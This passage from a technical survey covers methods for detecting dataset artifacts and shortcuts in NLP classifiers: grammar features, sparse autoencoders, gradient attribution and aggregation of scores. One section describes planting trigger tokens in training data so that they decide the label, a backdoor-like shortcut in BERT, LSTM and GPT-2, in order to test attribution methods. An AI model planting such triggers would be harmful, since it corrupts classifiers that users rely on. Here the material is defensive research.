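| SUBJ | Phrases like "his wife" and "his father" | 1,628 | 80.1% objective |
| SNLI | Verb replaced by an incompatible one, such as standing/sitting | 695 | 92.6% contradiction |
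| SNLI | Added adjective, such as ε/tall or ε/sad | 1,945 | 72.1% neutral |
| QQP | Both questions mention the same popular topic, such as New Year | 2,179 | 82.9% paraphrase |

The grouping is useful because it collects variants that a word list would list separately. In IMDB, the symbol that produces "8/10" also produces "my grade : d" and "1 / 2 from * * * *". The SUBJ pattern reflects the dataset's sources, which were plot summaries for objective sentences and reviews for subjective ones.

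Some of these features are partly legitimate, since replacing "standing" with "sitting" often creates a contradiction. Friedman and colleagues leave users of the list to decide which features are undesirable.

They then examined whether models fail when a feature points to the wrong label. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and QQP and split the validation examples containing each feature into supporting examples, which have the feature's usual label, and counterexamples, which have another. For replaced verbs, BERT got 99.4 percent of the supporting examples right but only 55.6 percent of the counterexamples. For shared topics in QQP, the figures were 98.4 and 56.9 percent. RoBERTa had a smaller gap for both features. Of the 18 features they tested, only the deletion of words from the first question in QQP showed no gap for either model.

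Some of these figures come from very few examples. The training data has only 50 counterexamples for replaced verbs, and the validation set is about a quarter as large, so BERT's 55.6 percent is probably based on about a dozen examples. Counterexamples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the feature.

Friedman and colleagues built counterexamples by inserting features into SNLI validation pairs. For the premise "Two black dogs splash around on the beach", for instance, they changed the hypothesis to "The dogs are playing with a white ball". The colors describe different things, so the pair should be neutral. After edits of this kind, BERT wrongly answered "contradiction" for 71.1 percent of 281 examples it had originally classified correctly. Adding an adjective to the subject of a contradiction led it to answer "neutral" for 45.6 percent of 1,470 examples. These rates are somewhat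 inflated, because an example with several edited versions counted as an error if the model got any of them wrong.

To test whether the grammar was worth using, they removed information from its features in two stages. The results below are for nouns such as "man" and "woman" in the subject of an SNLI sentence.

| Definition of the feature | Training pairs that have it | Share that are contradictions | BERT's accuracy on counterexamples |
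|---|---|---|---|
| The grammar aligns "man" in the premise with "woman" in the hypothesis | 1,235 | 91% | 61.5% |
| "Man" is anywhere in the premise and "woman" anywhere in the hypothesis | 3,299 | 66% | 81.1% |
| "Woman" is anywhere in the hypothesis | 28,372 | 36% | 84.2% |

The simplest version is barely above the 33 percent expected by chance, so counting single words would miss most of the pattern. In QQP, however, the grammar features were hardly better than unaligned pairs of words or phrases, which take much less computation.

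The main practical limit is the length of the texts. The time to analyze a pair grows with the cube of each text's length, so doubling both lengths makes the analysis take 64 times as long. Friedman and colleagues therefore had to leave out about 20 percent of SNLI and 30 percent of QQP. They also note that using one tree for both texts is less reasonable if their structures differ greatly.

Every feature is a particular piece of text, so no single feature can represent overall length or the degree of overlap. In QQP, many of the top features for paraphrases were words or phrases aligned across the two questions, and many of those for non-paraphrases were words with no counterpart in the other question. A reader had to infer from these examples that overlap was the general pattern.

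### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Grammar features consist of specific words, so they cannot capture every wording of a complaint about rude staff. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) search text embeddings for features that capture a meaning however it is worded. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 1,536, that a neural network computes from a text. Similar texts get similar lists, but people can rarely interpret the individual numbers.

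A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the embedding $e$ as a set of features $z$, nearly all of them zero for any one text, and then rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimize the squared difference between $e$ and $\hat e$. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognizable property of the text.

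The method, HypotheSAEs, takes texts and a target such as a label or rating, and produces a list of short descriptions. It trains the autoencoder without the target. A regression then predicts the target from the autoencoder's features, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The features with nonzero coefficients are the candidates. For each candidate, a language model compares texts in which it is strongly active with texts in which it is weakly active, and describes the difference.

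The description might not match the feature, so its predictive power needs separate attention. Let $S(Z)$ be the absolute difference in the average target between texts with and without feature $Z$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\hat Z$ indicate whether the description fits a text. Movva and colleagues prove that

$$S(\hat Z)\ \ge\ S(Z)-\delta,\qquad \delta=\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\Pr[Z=0])}$$

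Here precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. If the feature is rare, the denominator is close to 1. For a feature with $S=0.30$, a description with 90 percent precision and recall then guarantees a difference of about 0.20. At 70 percent precision and recall, no difference is guaranteed, although the description may still predict the target.

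They tested the method on three datasets, which paired headlines with clicks, restaurant reviews with ratings, and speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. The method proposed 20 descriptions for each dataset. A language model then marked which descriptions fit each text in held-out data, and a regression tested whether each description still predicted the target when the others were included. After a Bonferroni correction, 45 of the 60 descriptions were significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three rival methods.

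Some of the results could be artifacts, depending on the task, although these were not searches for artifacts. For example, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted that a speaker was Republican. The speeches are from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled Congress, so the phrase may indicate who was managing the chamber's business, and a classifier of political views should not depend on it.

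### Applying the method to human preferences

The same approach works on preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses from a language model. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven such datasets. They subtracted one response's embedding from the other's and trained an autoencoder on the differences, with 32 features per dataset and about four active for each pair. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affects a response's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant. Without that control, features related to length appear among the predictors.

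On LMArena, where users compare anonymous models, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. On another dataset, Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, as when a user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event. A model trained on these choices might learn to avoid the topic even when it is relevant.

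The descriptions were less reliable than the features. For each description, a language model judged which response fit it better in each of 300 held-out pairs. On average, these judgments correlated significantly with the feature for only 19.6 of the 32 descriptions, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then took the ten strongest features from each of five datasets, and 43 of these 50 significantly predicted people's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a rival method that asks a language model to propose principles from individual pairs, got 28 of 50. The 43 of 50 is weaker evidence than the 45 of 60 for HypotheSAEs, because the researchers do not say they used held-out pairs for this test.

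They also showed that the refusal feature affects what a model learns. After training on LMArena, a reward model, which learns to predict people's choices, got only 8.9 percent of safety questions right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When they reversed the labels of the 1,000 training pairs in which the feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2 percent.

An autoencoder can only find what the embedding contains. Movva and colleagues excluded mathematics and coding questions partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. Their features also don't take the request into account, so they cannot represent "mentions sustainability when nobody asked about it". The features predicted choices with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap was much wider on the HH-RLHF dataset,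 where the scores were 0.59 and 0.79. Neither study used NLI data, so it is unclear whether this approach would find relations between two sentences, such as word overlap.

### Recent extensions

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in several tests of other uses. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues, the team behind HypotheSAEs, argue that sparse autoencoders may be a weak tool for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that corrupted characters were more common in the responses of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B than in those of a Qwen3 model, a difference few people would have thought to look for.

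Work from 2026 mostly changes how the features are selected or used. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for known variables, such as a text's topic or period, when selecting features. This can reveal a pattern that points to opposite labels in two groups and cancels out across the whole dataset. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the features to find readable signs of machine-written text and builds classifiers from them.

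HypotheSAEs analyzes only the dataset. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also analyzes a trained classifier, using a visual tool called SAEfarer that relates each feature to the classifier's predictions and errors. A feature common among the errors is a good candidate artifact, but it may only mark difficult texts. Ravuru and Srivastava avoid vague descriptions by having a language model write each candidate as a short program that returns true or false for any text.

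## Gradient attribution for one prediction, and tests with planted shortcuts

Word counts and searches for larger patterns mostly describe a dataset. Attribution scores instead estimate how much each part of a text contributed to one prediction by a trained classifier. Many attribution methods use gradients, because the software that trains a network already calculates them.

Different attribution methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows an SST-2 review in which one method gives the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word and another gives it the lowest, for the same prediction by the same BERT model. Someone who suspects that the classifier reacts to actors' names could take this review as evidence for or against that suspicion. To find out which methods to trust, Bastings and colleagues planted artifacts in the training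 data, so they knew which words should score highest.

### Turning a gradient into a score

A model like BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own embedding, which has 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the label it predicts. The gradient for the token is

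$$g_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This is another list of 768 numbers. Each one is the rate at which the output changes if the corresponding number in the embedding rises slightly and everything else stays the same.

To rank tokens, we need a single number for each. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient:

$$s_i=\lVert g_i\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j g_{ij}^2}$$

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token. It is never negative, so it can't distinguish tokens that support the prediction from tokens that count against it.

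Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and adds up the results:

$$s_i=g_i\cdot x_i=\textstyle\sum_j g_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

This is a straight-line estimate of how much the output would fall if the token's embedding were reduced to zero. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) used a version of it for BERT because its sign shows whether a token supports the prediction or counts against it.

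Gradient norm and gradient times input can rank the same tokens in opposite orders. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions. One token has the gradient (0.3, −0.4) and the embedding (4, 3), and another has the gradient (0.1, 0.1) and the embedding (1, 1). The gradient norm is 0.5 for the first token and about 0.14 for the second, but gradient times input is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 for the first and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for the second.

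### When the gradient is zero

Both scores can miss a word that fully explains the prediction. Suppose a review contains two words, each of which is enough to make it positive. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the classifier's output be

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

With both words present, the sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so a small change in either input leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, as are the gradient norm and gradient times input. Deleting one word at a time also gives each word a score of 0, because the other word keeps the output at 1.

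*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG), which avoid this problem, known as saturation. The method starts from a reference input $b$ that represents the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from there to the real input and averages the gradients along the way:

$$s_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

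In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where the output is $\min(1,2\alpha)$. Both gradients are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance from the reference, which is 1 for each word, gives each word a score of 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much the output rises between (0, 0) and (1, 1). This property, called completeness, holds for any input and reference:

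$$\sum_i s_i=f(x)-f(b)$$

Software approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points, such as 100 of them. If the only point is the real input and the reference is all zeros, the formula reduces to gradient times input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes this equivalence and adds that researchers who study the internals of language models rediscovered gradient times input under the name "attribution patching".

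### Choices left to the user

Completeness holds for every reference input, so it does not help in choosing one. In the example, the reference input (0.5, 0.5) gives both words a score of 0, because the output is already 1 there. The scores still add up to the change in output, which is also 0.

Text has no obvious equivalent of the black image that can replace an image input. Common choices are an embedding of zeros, the padding token that fills up short inputs, and the mask token, which BERT learned to treat as a missing word during pretraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution is only valid if the model has been trained on the kind of altered input that the method uses. For BERT, the mask token comes closest to meeting this condition, but models that generate text from left to right generally have no such token.

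The user must also choose whether to explain the classifier's raw score, called a logit, or the probability $p$ computed from it. For a classifier with two labels, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$. That factor is the same for every token, so the choice doesn't change a ranking by gradient norm or gradient times input. It can change a ranking by IG, because $p$ varies along the path IG uses, and explaining the probability gives little weight to points where the model is confident.

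Finally, the user must choose how to reduce a token's gradient to one number. Some researchers have used the mean of its components instead of the norm. In the mean, large positive and negative components cancel out, even though both show that the output is sensitive to the token.

### Planting an artifact

It is hard to tell which of these choices is best, because normally nobody knows which words a model relies on. Comparing the scores with words that people mark as important may not settle this, since the model may be using other words. *ICE* (2026) found no correlation, across three models, between how well scores reflected a model's behavior and how well they matched human markings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, considers planted artifacts important because they provide a known answer about the model itself.

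Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of rules, using special tokens that did not occur in the original data:

- **Single token.** One token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They added each rule to three datasets. SST-2 has short texts of about 20 tokens, and IMDB reviews are about ten times as long. The third, Toxicity, contains Wikipedia comments, 9 percent of which are toxic. To create each synthetic example, they copied a text, inserted the special tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule, regardless of what the text said. These examples increased the size of each dataset by 20 percent.

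For the two-token rules, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so the model couldn't learn the rule from one token alone. Filippova and Ebert (2022) illustrate this in a blog post about the study, using the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 because "zeroa" comes first, while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its positive label.

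They then checked that the models had learned the rules as shortcuts. On test sets in which every example contained a planted rule, the models were at least 99.7 percent accurate. Models trained only on the original data got 50 percent, so nothing else in the texts predicted the new labels. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer looking at the usual test score would hardly have noticed the shortcuts.

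### What the methods found

The main measure was precision at k, the share of the top k tokens that belong to the planted rule. Here k is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the others. A precision of 0.5 on a two-token rule can therefore mean that the method reliably finds one token but misses the other.

Bastings and colleagues also tested LIME, which needs no gradients. It repeatedly hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. They applied all the methods to BERT and to an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. Each range below covers the three datasets. The IG figures are for logits, and the LIME figures are based on 3,000 altered copies of each text.

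| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| IG from zeros | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
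| IG from the mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
| IG from the padding token | 0.28–0.79 | 0.27–0.47 | 0.14–0.27 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.67–0.85 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

For BERT, the simplest method, the gradient norm, was clearly the best. It scored between 0.87 and 1.00, with the lowest score on long IMDB reviews. The mean of the same gradients scored only 0.34 to 0.46. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had used the mean in an earlier test and found a planted word in SST-2 only 12 to 13 percent of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute that result to the averaging.

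IG did much worse than its mathematical properties might suggest, and its results for BERT depended heavily on the settings, with precision ranging from 0.10 to 0.99 across all those tested. With a reference of zeros, its precision was the same as that of gradient times input for all nine combinations of dataset and rule, so averaging gradients along a path brought no benefit. The mask token was usually a better reference. For the ordered pair in SST-2, it raised precision from 0.31 to 0.71, while the padding token lowered it to 0.14. With the mask token as reference, switching from logits to probabilities lowered precision for the single-token rule in Toxicity from 0.69 to 0.27.

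For the LSTM, the order was largely reversed. Gradient times input beat the gradient norm in seven of nine combinations and tied in one. The gradient norm scored close to 0.5 on every two-token rule, which suggests that it usually found one token and missed the other. On IMDB, a reader would have had to check the top 50 tokens on average to find both tokens of an ordered pair. Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because it has connections that carry information past each layer, but they did not test this.

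### Searching without knowing the type of shortcut

These results make it hard to choose a method without knowing what kind of shortcut to expect, because a method that finds a single planted word can miss a token in context. For the LSTM, gradient times input would pass a single-word test perfectly on all three datasets, but its precision for a token in context on IMDB was only 0.35. One of the two tokens usually ranked so low that finding both required going through 212 tokens on average, compared with 161 for a random order.

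A more careful approach is to plant several types of artifacts in one's own data, train the model one intends to examine, and choose a method that does well on all of them. This requires extra training runs and covers only the types one thinks to plant. Without such a test, LIME is a reasonable default because its lowest precision in the table is higher than any other method's, at no less than 0.59 for either model. But LIME needs thousands of predictions for each text, while the gradient norm needs a single backward pass.

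Finding half of a shortcut may still be useful, because if one strange token keeps appearing at the top, a person will probably read the examples that contain it and may notice the other token. The scores themselves do not show that two tokens work together or that their order matters.

All three rules consist of particular tokens, and Bastings and colleagues did not test abstract features such as word overlap. Han and colleagues point out that the answer in NLI often depends on how several words relate to each other. If the premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager", a score for "secretary" does little to show whether the model processed the passive correctly or relied only on the shared words.

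Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the gradient norm and the other methods on BERT, which is large and consistent. The planted rules were also unusually easy to learn, since they were always right and appeared in about a sixth of the training examples. Most real artifacts are weaker, and many are words whose meaning the model also needs, unlike the planted tokens.

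### Rare and unreliable artifacts

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) made the test more realistic by planting actors' names in IMDB reviews. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to classify the reviews.

Very few examples were enough to create a shortcut. When the names appeared in 0.3 percent of the training reviews, the model's accuracy on positive reviews was 84.1 percent with the original actor's name and 54.3 percent with the "negative" name. At 1 percent, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong name. Even a name that matched its usual label only 80 percent of the time, at a frequency of 0.1 percent, reduced accuracy by 4 points on reviews with the opposite label.

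To compare attribution methods, they gave the model 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the "negative" name and once with a random one, and checked whether the scores could be used to distinguish the two names. IG was worse at this than LIME at every frequency they tested. A new method based on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. It also needed only one run of the model per text, compared with 3,000 for LIME. But the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, so the comparison favors it. They did not test the gradient norm, so it is unclear whether its success with BERT would carry over.

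### Tests on larger language models

Large language models often learn a task from examples in the prompt, without further training. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) planted one decisive example among ten. In one task, most of the examples turned "aa" into "aaaa", which fits both adding two letters and doubling the number of letters. A single example with three letters revealed which rule was correct. The researchers added up the attribution scores of the tokens in each example and checked whether the decisive example had the highest total.

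They tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Among the gradient methods, the gradient norm usually did best and IG had the lowest accuracy on all six tasks. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models. For the smallest Gemma model, zeros were a better reference than padding tokens on every task. Bastings and colleagues found the reverse for BERT with the single-token rule in SST-2.

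The ground truth in this test is less certain than in the one by Bastings and colleagues. Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example from a task about picking a letter from a sequence. The smallest Gemma model still got 98.0 percent of the questions right when the correct rule was to pick the letter in a certain position, but only 0.5 percent when it was to pick the odd one out. The model evidently used the position rule by default, so the decisive example may not have influenced the answer much in about half of the questions. A method that ranked another example first in those cases was not necessarily wrong.

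In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in a long irrelevant text and asked language models for it. They measured what share of the total attribution score went to the instructions, the password message and the question. In prompts of 1,000 tokens, these parts made up 7.5 percent of the text. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they received 11.5 percent of the total gradient norm and 12.2 percent of gradient times input. In prompts of 4,000 tokens, they made up 1.9 percent of the text and received 2.3 and 1.7 percent. The two methods did similarly badly on a Mistral model and on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with output from DeepSeek-R1. A new method that adjusts the model's attention to each token gave these parts 41.8 percent of the score for Llama 2 at 1,000 tokens, still less than half.

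These shares may understate how well gradient methods find shortcuts. A method can rank the password first and still give most of its total score to thousands of irrelevant tokens, each with a small amount. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They removed the half of each document's tokens with the lowest gradient norms and had Qwen3-14B answer questions about the rest. It got 79.6 percent right, compared with 45.5 percent when all tokens had the same score, so that removal ignored their importance. But when they removed 95 percent of the tokens, accuracy fell to 10.1 percent with gradient norms, compared with 36.2 percent with the best existing method they tested.

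The case against IG on large models is not settled. *GrAInS* (2025) used attribution to choose which tokens to target when steering a model's output, and found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared. A method can work well for steering without being good at locating a planted word, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence against IG. IG also takes a lot of memory, and *ICE* left it out for models with 7 billion parameters or more for that reason. All gradient methods require access to the model's weights, which companies do not release for many of the strongest models.

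None of these tests repeats the original protocol on a large model. Ye and colleagues looked for whole examples in a prompt, and Zhang and colleagues looked for a passage the model had to copy from, rather than a word that a classifier wrongly learned to associate with a label.

### Scores when there is nothing to find

An attribution method always ranks some token first, even if the model has learned nothing. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random periods and commas, with random labels. As expected, the models performed at chance. With unbiased attribution scores, each position and each symbol would rank first about equally often.

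They applied six attribution methods to models from ten training runs each. In every combination of model, method and dataset, the results deviated from this even pattern by more than chance could explain. On ModernBERT, for example, plain gradients gave much higher scores to the beginning of the sequence, while IG scores were more even across positions but higher for periods than for commas. Some of this bias may come from the models, since a network trained on random labels can still react more to some positions than to others. But different methods gave different patterns for the same model, so part of the bias must come from the methods. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report a related problem with images, where attribution scores depended more on how much a feature stood out than on how informative it was.

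Summing scores over many examples does not remove this kind of bias, because a preference for periods or for the first word recurs in every example and will look like a pattern in the data. One possible safeguard is to train a second model on the same texts with shuffled labels and compare the two models' token rankings. A token that ranks high for both models is a poor candidate feature.

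## Adding attribution scores over a whole dataset

A high attribution score for "Spielberg" in one film review may be a quirk of that review, so researchers combine each word's scores across a dataset and rank the vocabulary by the result.

### Sums, averages and rare words

Adding up a word's scores favors common words, because attribution scores are noisy and even "the" receives a small score each time it occurs. Gradient norms make this worse, because they are never negative, so the noise can't cancel out. Averaging favors rare words, because a word that occurs once can get a very high score by luck.

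*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) reports both problems in a classifier that separates spam from ordinary reviews of toys. It uses a method called Anchor, which keeps one word of a text and has a language model randomly replace others. If the prediction nearly always stays the same, the word is an anchor. Let $A^+(w)$ be the number of times a word is an anchor in texts that receive a given label, and $A^-(w)$ the number of times it occurs there without being one. For ordinary reviews, the top words were "not", "but", "it" and "the" when ranked by $A^+$, and "narrower", "tipping", "expanding" and "mouths" when ranked by the average, $A^+/(A^++A^-)$.

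Their alternative assumes that a fixed share of anchors are mistakes. If that share is one half, the score is

$$q(w)=2\,\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')}-\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}$$

"The" now drops out of the top ten because it makes up a large share of the non-anchors, and "disappointment", "broke" and "small" move up. Mor and colleagues then deleted the top 20 words from the texts and measured how much the model's confidence fell. Averaging did worst. The plain count did about as well as the new score, but its list is harder to read.

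They also tested some of the top words. In tweets about the coronavirus, "hand" ranked first for positive sentiment, probably because people were writing about hand sanitizer. Adding "I bought hand sanitizers" to tweets with other labels lowered the classifier's accuracy by 44 percent, while adding "I bought sanitizers" lowered it by 2 percent.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, averaged the scores and subtracted a penalty for rarity. Their attribution score is the attention that BERT's final layer pays to a word when it computes the summary vector used for classification. They multiplied it by the probability of the predicted label and made it negative if the prediction was negative. If $\bar a_t$ is the average for word $t$ and $c_t$ is the number of times it occurs, its importance is

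$$\hat I_t=\log\frac{\bar a_t}{\sum_{t'}\bar a_{t'}}-\frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)}$$

Dividing by the total puts the scores on a common scale without changing their order. A word found mostly in negative predictions has a negative average, and the logarithm of a negative number is normally undefined. The published description does not cover this case.

With $\lambda=4$, one of the values they tried, a word seen once loses 5.8 and a word seen 500 times loses 0.64. Because these are differences between logarithms, the rare word needs an average about 170 times as high to rank equally. Three invented words show the effect (the last column leaves out the division by the total):

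| Word | Occurrences | Average score | Sum | Log of average, minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | −4.95 |
| "terrible" | 800 | 0.60 | 480 | −1.11 |
| A misspelling | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | −5.88 |

The sum ranks "the" first and the average ranks the misspelling first, but the penalized score ranks "terrible" first.

The choice of $\lambda$ is arbitrary. The top 50 words for $\lambda=4$ overlapped by 78 percent with those for $\lambda=6$, but by only 56 percent with those for $\lambda=10$. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as not very sensitive to this setting.

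### Removing the legitimate features

Most words at the top of such a ranking belong there. For SST-2, the list began with "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating". Wang and colleagues therefore used a three-step procedure to get from important words to candidate features:

1. **Extract important words.** Rank the vocabulary by $\hat I_t$.
2. **Compare two datasets.** Apply the same model to a second dataset for the same task, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and rank words by the difference. "Great" should matter in reviews of anything, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews.
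3. **Replace words with synonyms.** Words like "delicious" survive the second step because they matter only for restaurants. Replace each remaining word with similar ones and discard it if the model's accuracy barely changes.

In the third step, for example, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction for one kitchen review from negative to positive. In the edited sentence, the writer hoped a product "would keep loaf I made fresh", and this awkward wording may have contributed to the change.

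Three paid annotators checked each word. The table shows the precision at 50 after each step, based on their judgments.

| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The steps helped to different degrees. On SST-2, nearly all the improvement came from the synonyms. On Amazon Kitchen, the first list already consisted mostly of words like "utensils" and "Cuisinart", so there was nothing left for the third step to improve.

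### What the annotators judged

The annotators saw several sentences containing a word and judged whether the word determines the sentiment. If they said no, the word counted as a shortcut. Their judgment shows that the word is not a legitimate feature, but not that the model relies on it.

Most words in a kitchen review do not determine its sentiment, so a random selection of words might also score close to 1.00, but Wang and colleagues do not report a random baseline. They apparently trained the model behind the Yelp list only on film reviews, so it can't have learned "burgers" and "patio", which are both on the confirmed list, from Yelp's labels. The annotators also confirmed "recycled" for SST-2, although calling a film recycled is usually a criticism.

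Replacing attention with integrated gradients (IG) hardly changed the results. Precision at 50 rose from 0.32 to 0.34 on SST-2 and from 0.56 to 0.60 on Yelp. IG had often failed to find planted words in BERT, so its success here may be due more to the later steps, or to the question the annotators were asked, than to IG.

A second task is a better test because the artifact is known. The data is 17,629 short biographies, and the model must tell surgeons from other physicians. The creators of this version had removed nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians, to encourage models to rely on gendered words. Six of the top ten words in Wang and colleagues' ranking were gendered ("ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he" and "his"), and the top 50 contained 9 of the 12 gendered words on a list drawn up in advance. However, a strong artifact with obvious vocabulary is easier to find than most.

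If the flagged words were important shortcuts, masking them should help a model on other datasets. Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed words in both training and test data and tested six transfers between SST-2, kitchen reviews and electronics reviews. The effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. The model trained on kitchen reviews already classified 99.15 percent of the reviews containing a flagged word correctly, so masking could fix few errors within that dataset.

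In the biographies, masking the words only during training reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 points, mainly by lowering accuracy for women from 99.5 to 92.4 percent. With masking in both training and testing, accuracy nearly returned to its original level and the gap was 4.6 points. The model may have found other clues to gender, or the women's biographies may have been easier to classify.

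### Habits that two datasets share

Comparing datasets works only if their artifacts differ, and annotators of different datasets often share habits. For example, annotators negate the premise to write contradictions, which ties "no" to contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI. Suppose "no" has an importance of 0.95 in SNLI and 0.90 in MultiNLI, while "dog" has 0.50 and 0.10. The differences are 0.05 and 0.40, so the comparison flags "dog" and treats "no" as a legitimate feature.

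A second dataset collected differently, such as one whose sentences were not written for the task, would avoid this. But to choose one, researchers have to suspect where the artifacts come from.

### Comparing attributions with word counts

Another approach compares a model's attributions with word–label statistics from its training data, so it needs no second dataset. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) ranks words for each label by local mutual information (LMI). It then computes IG scores for every training example and checks whether the highest-scoring word is in the top 5 percent of the LMI ranking.

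Du and colleagues found that BERT's highest-scoring word was among the top 5 percent of words ranked by word–label statistics in 25.3 percent of MultiNLI examples and 10.8 percent of FEVER examples. Counting any of the three highest-scoring words raised the figures to 66.0 and 31.4 percent. They conclude that models rely too heavily on these words. However, the top 5 percent consists mostly of function words, punctuation, numbers and negation words, which make up much of any English text. A word picked at random from each example might fall in this group just as often, and they do not report that rate.

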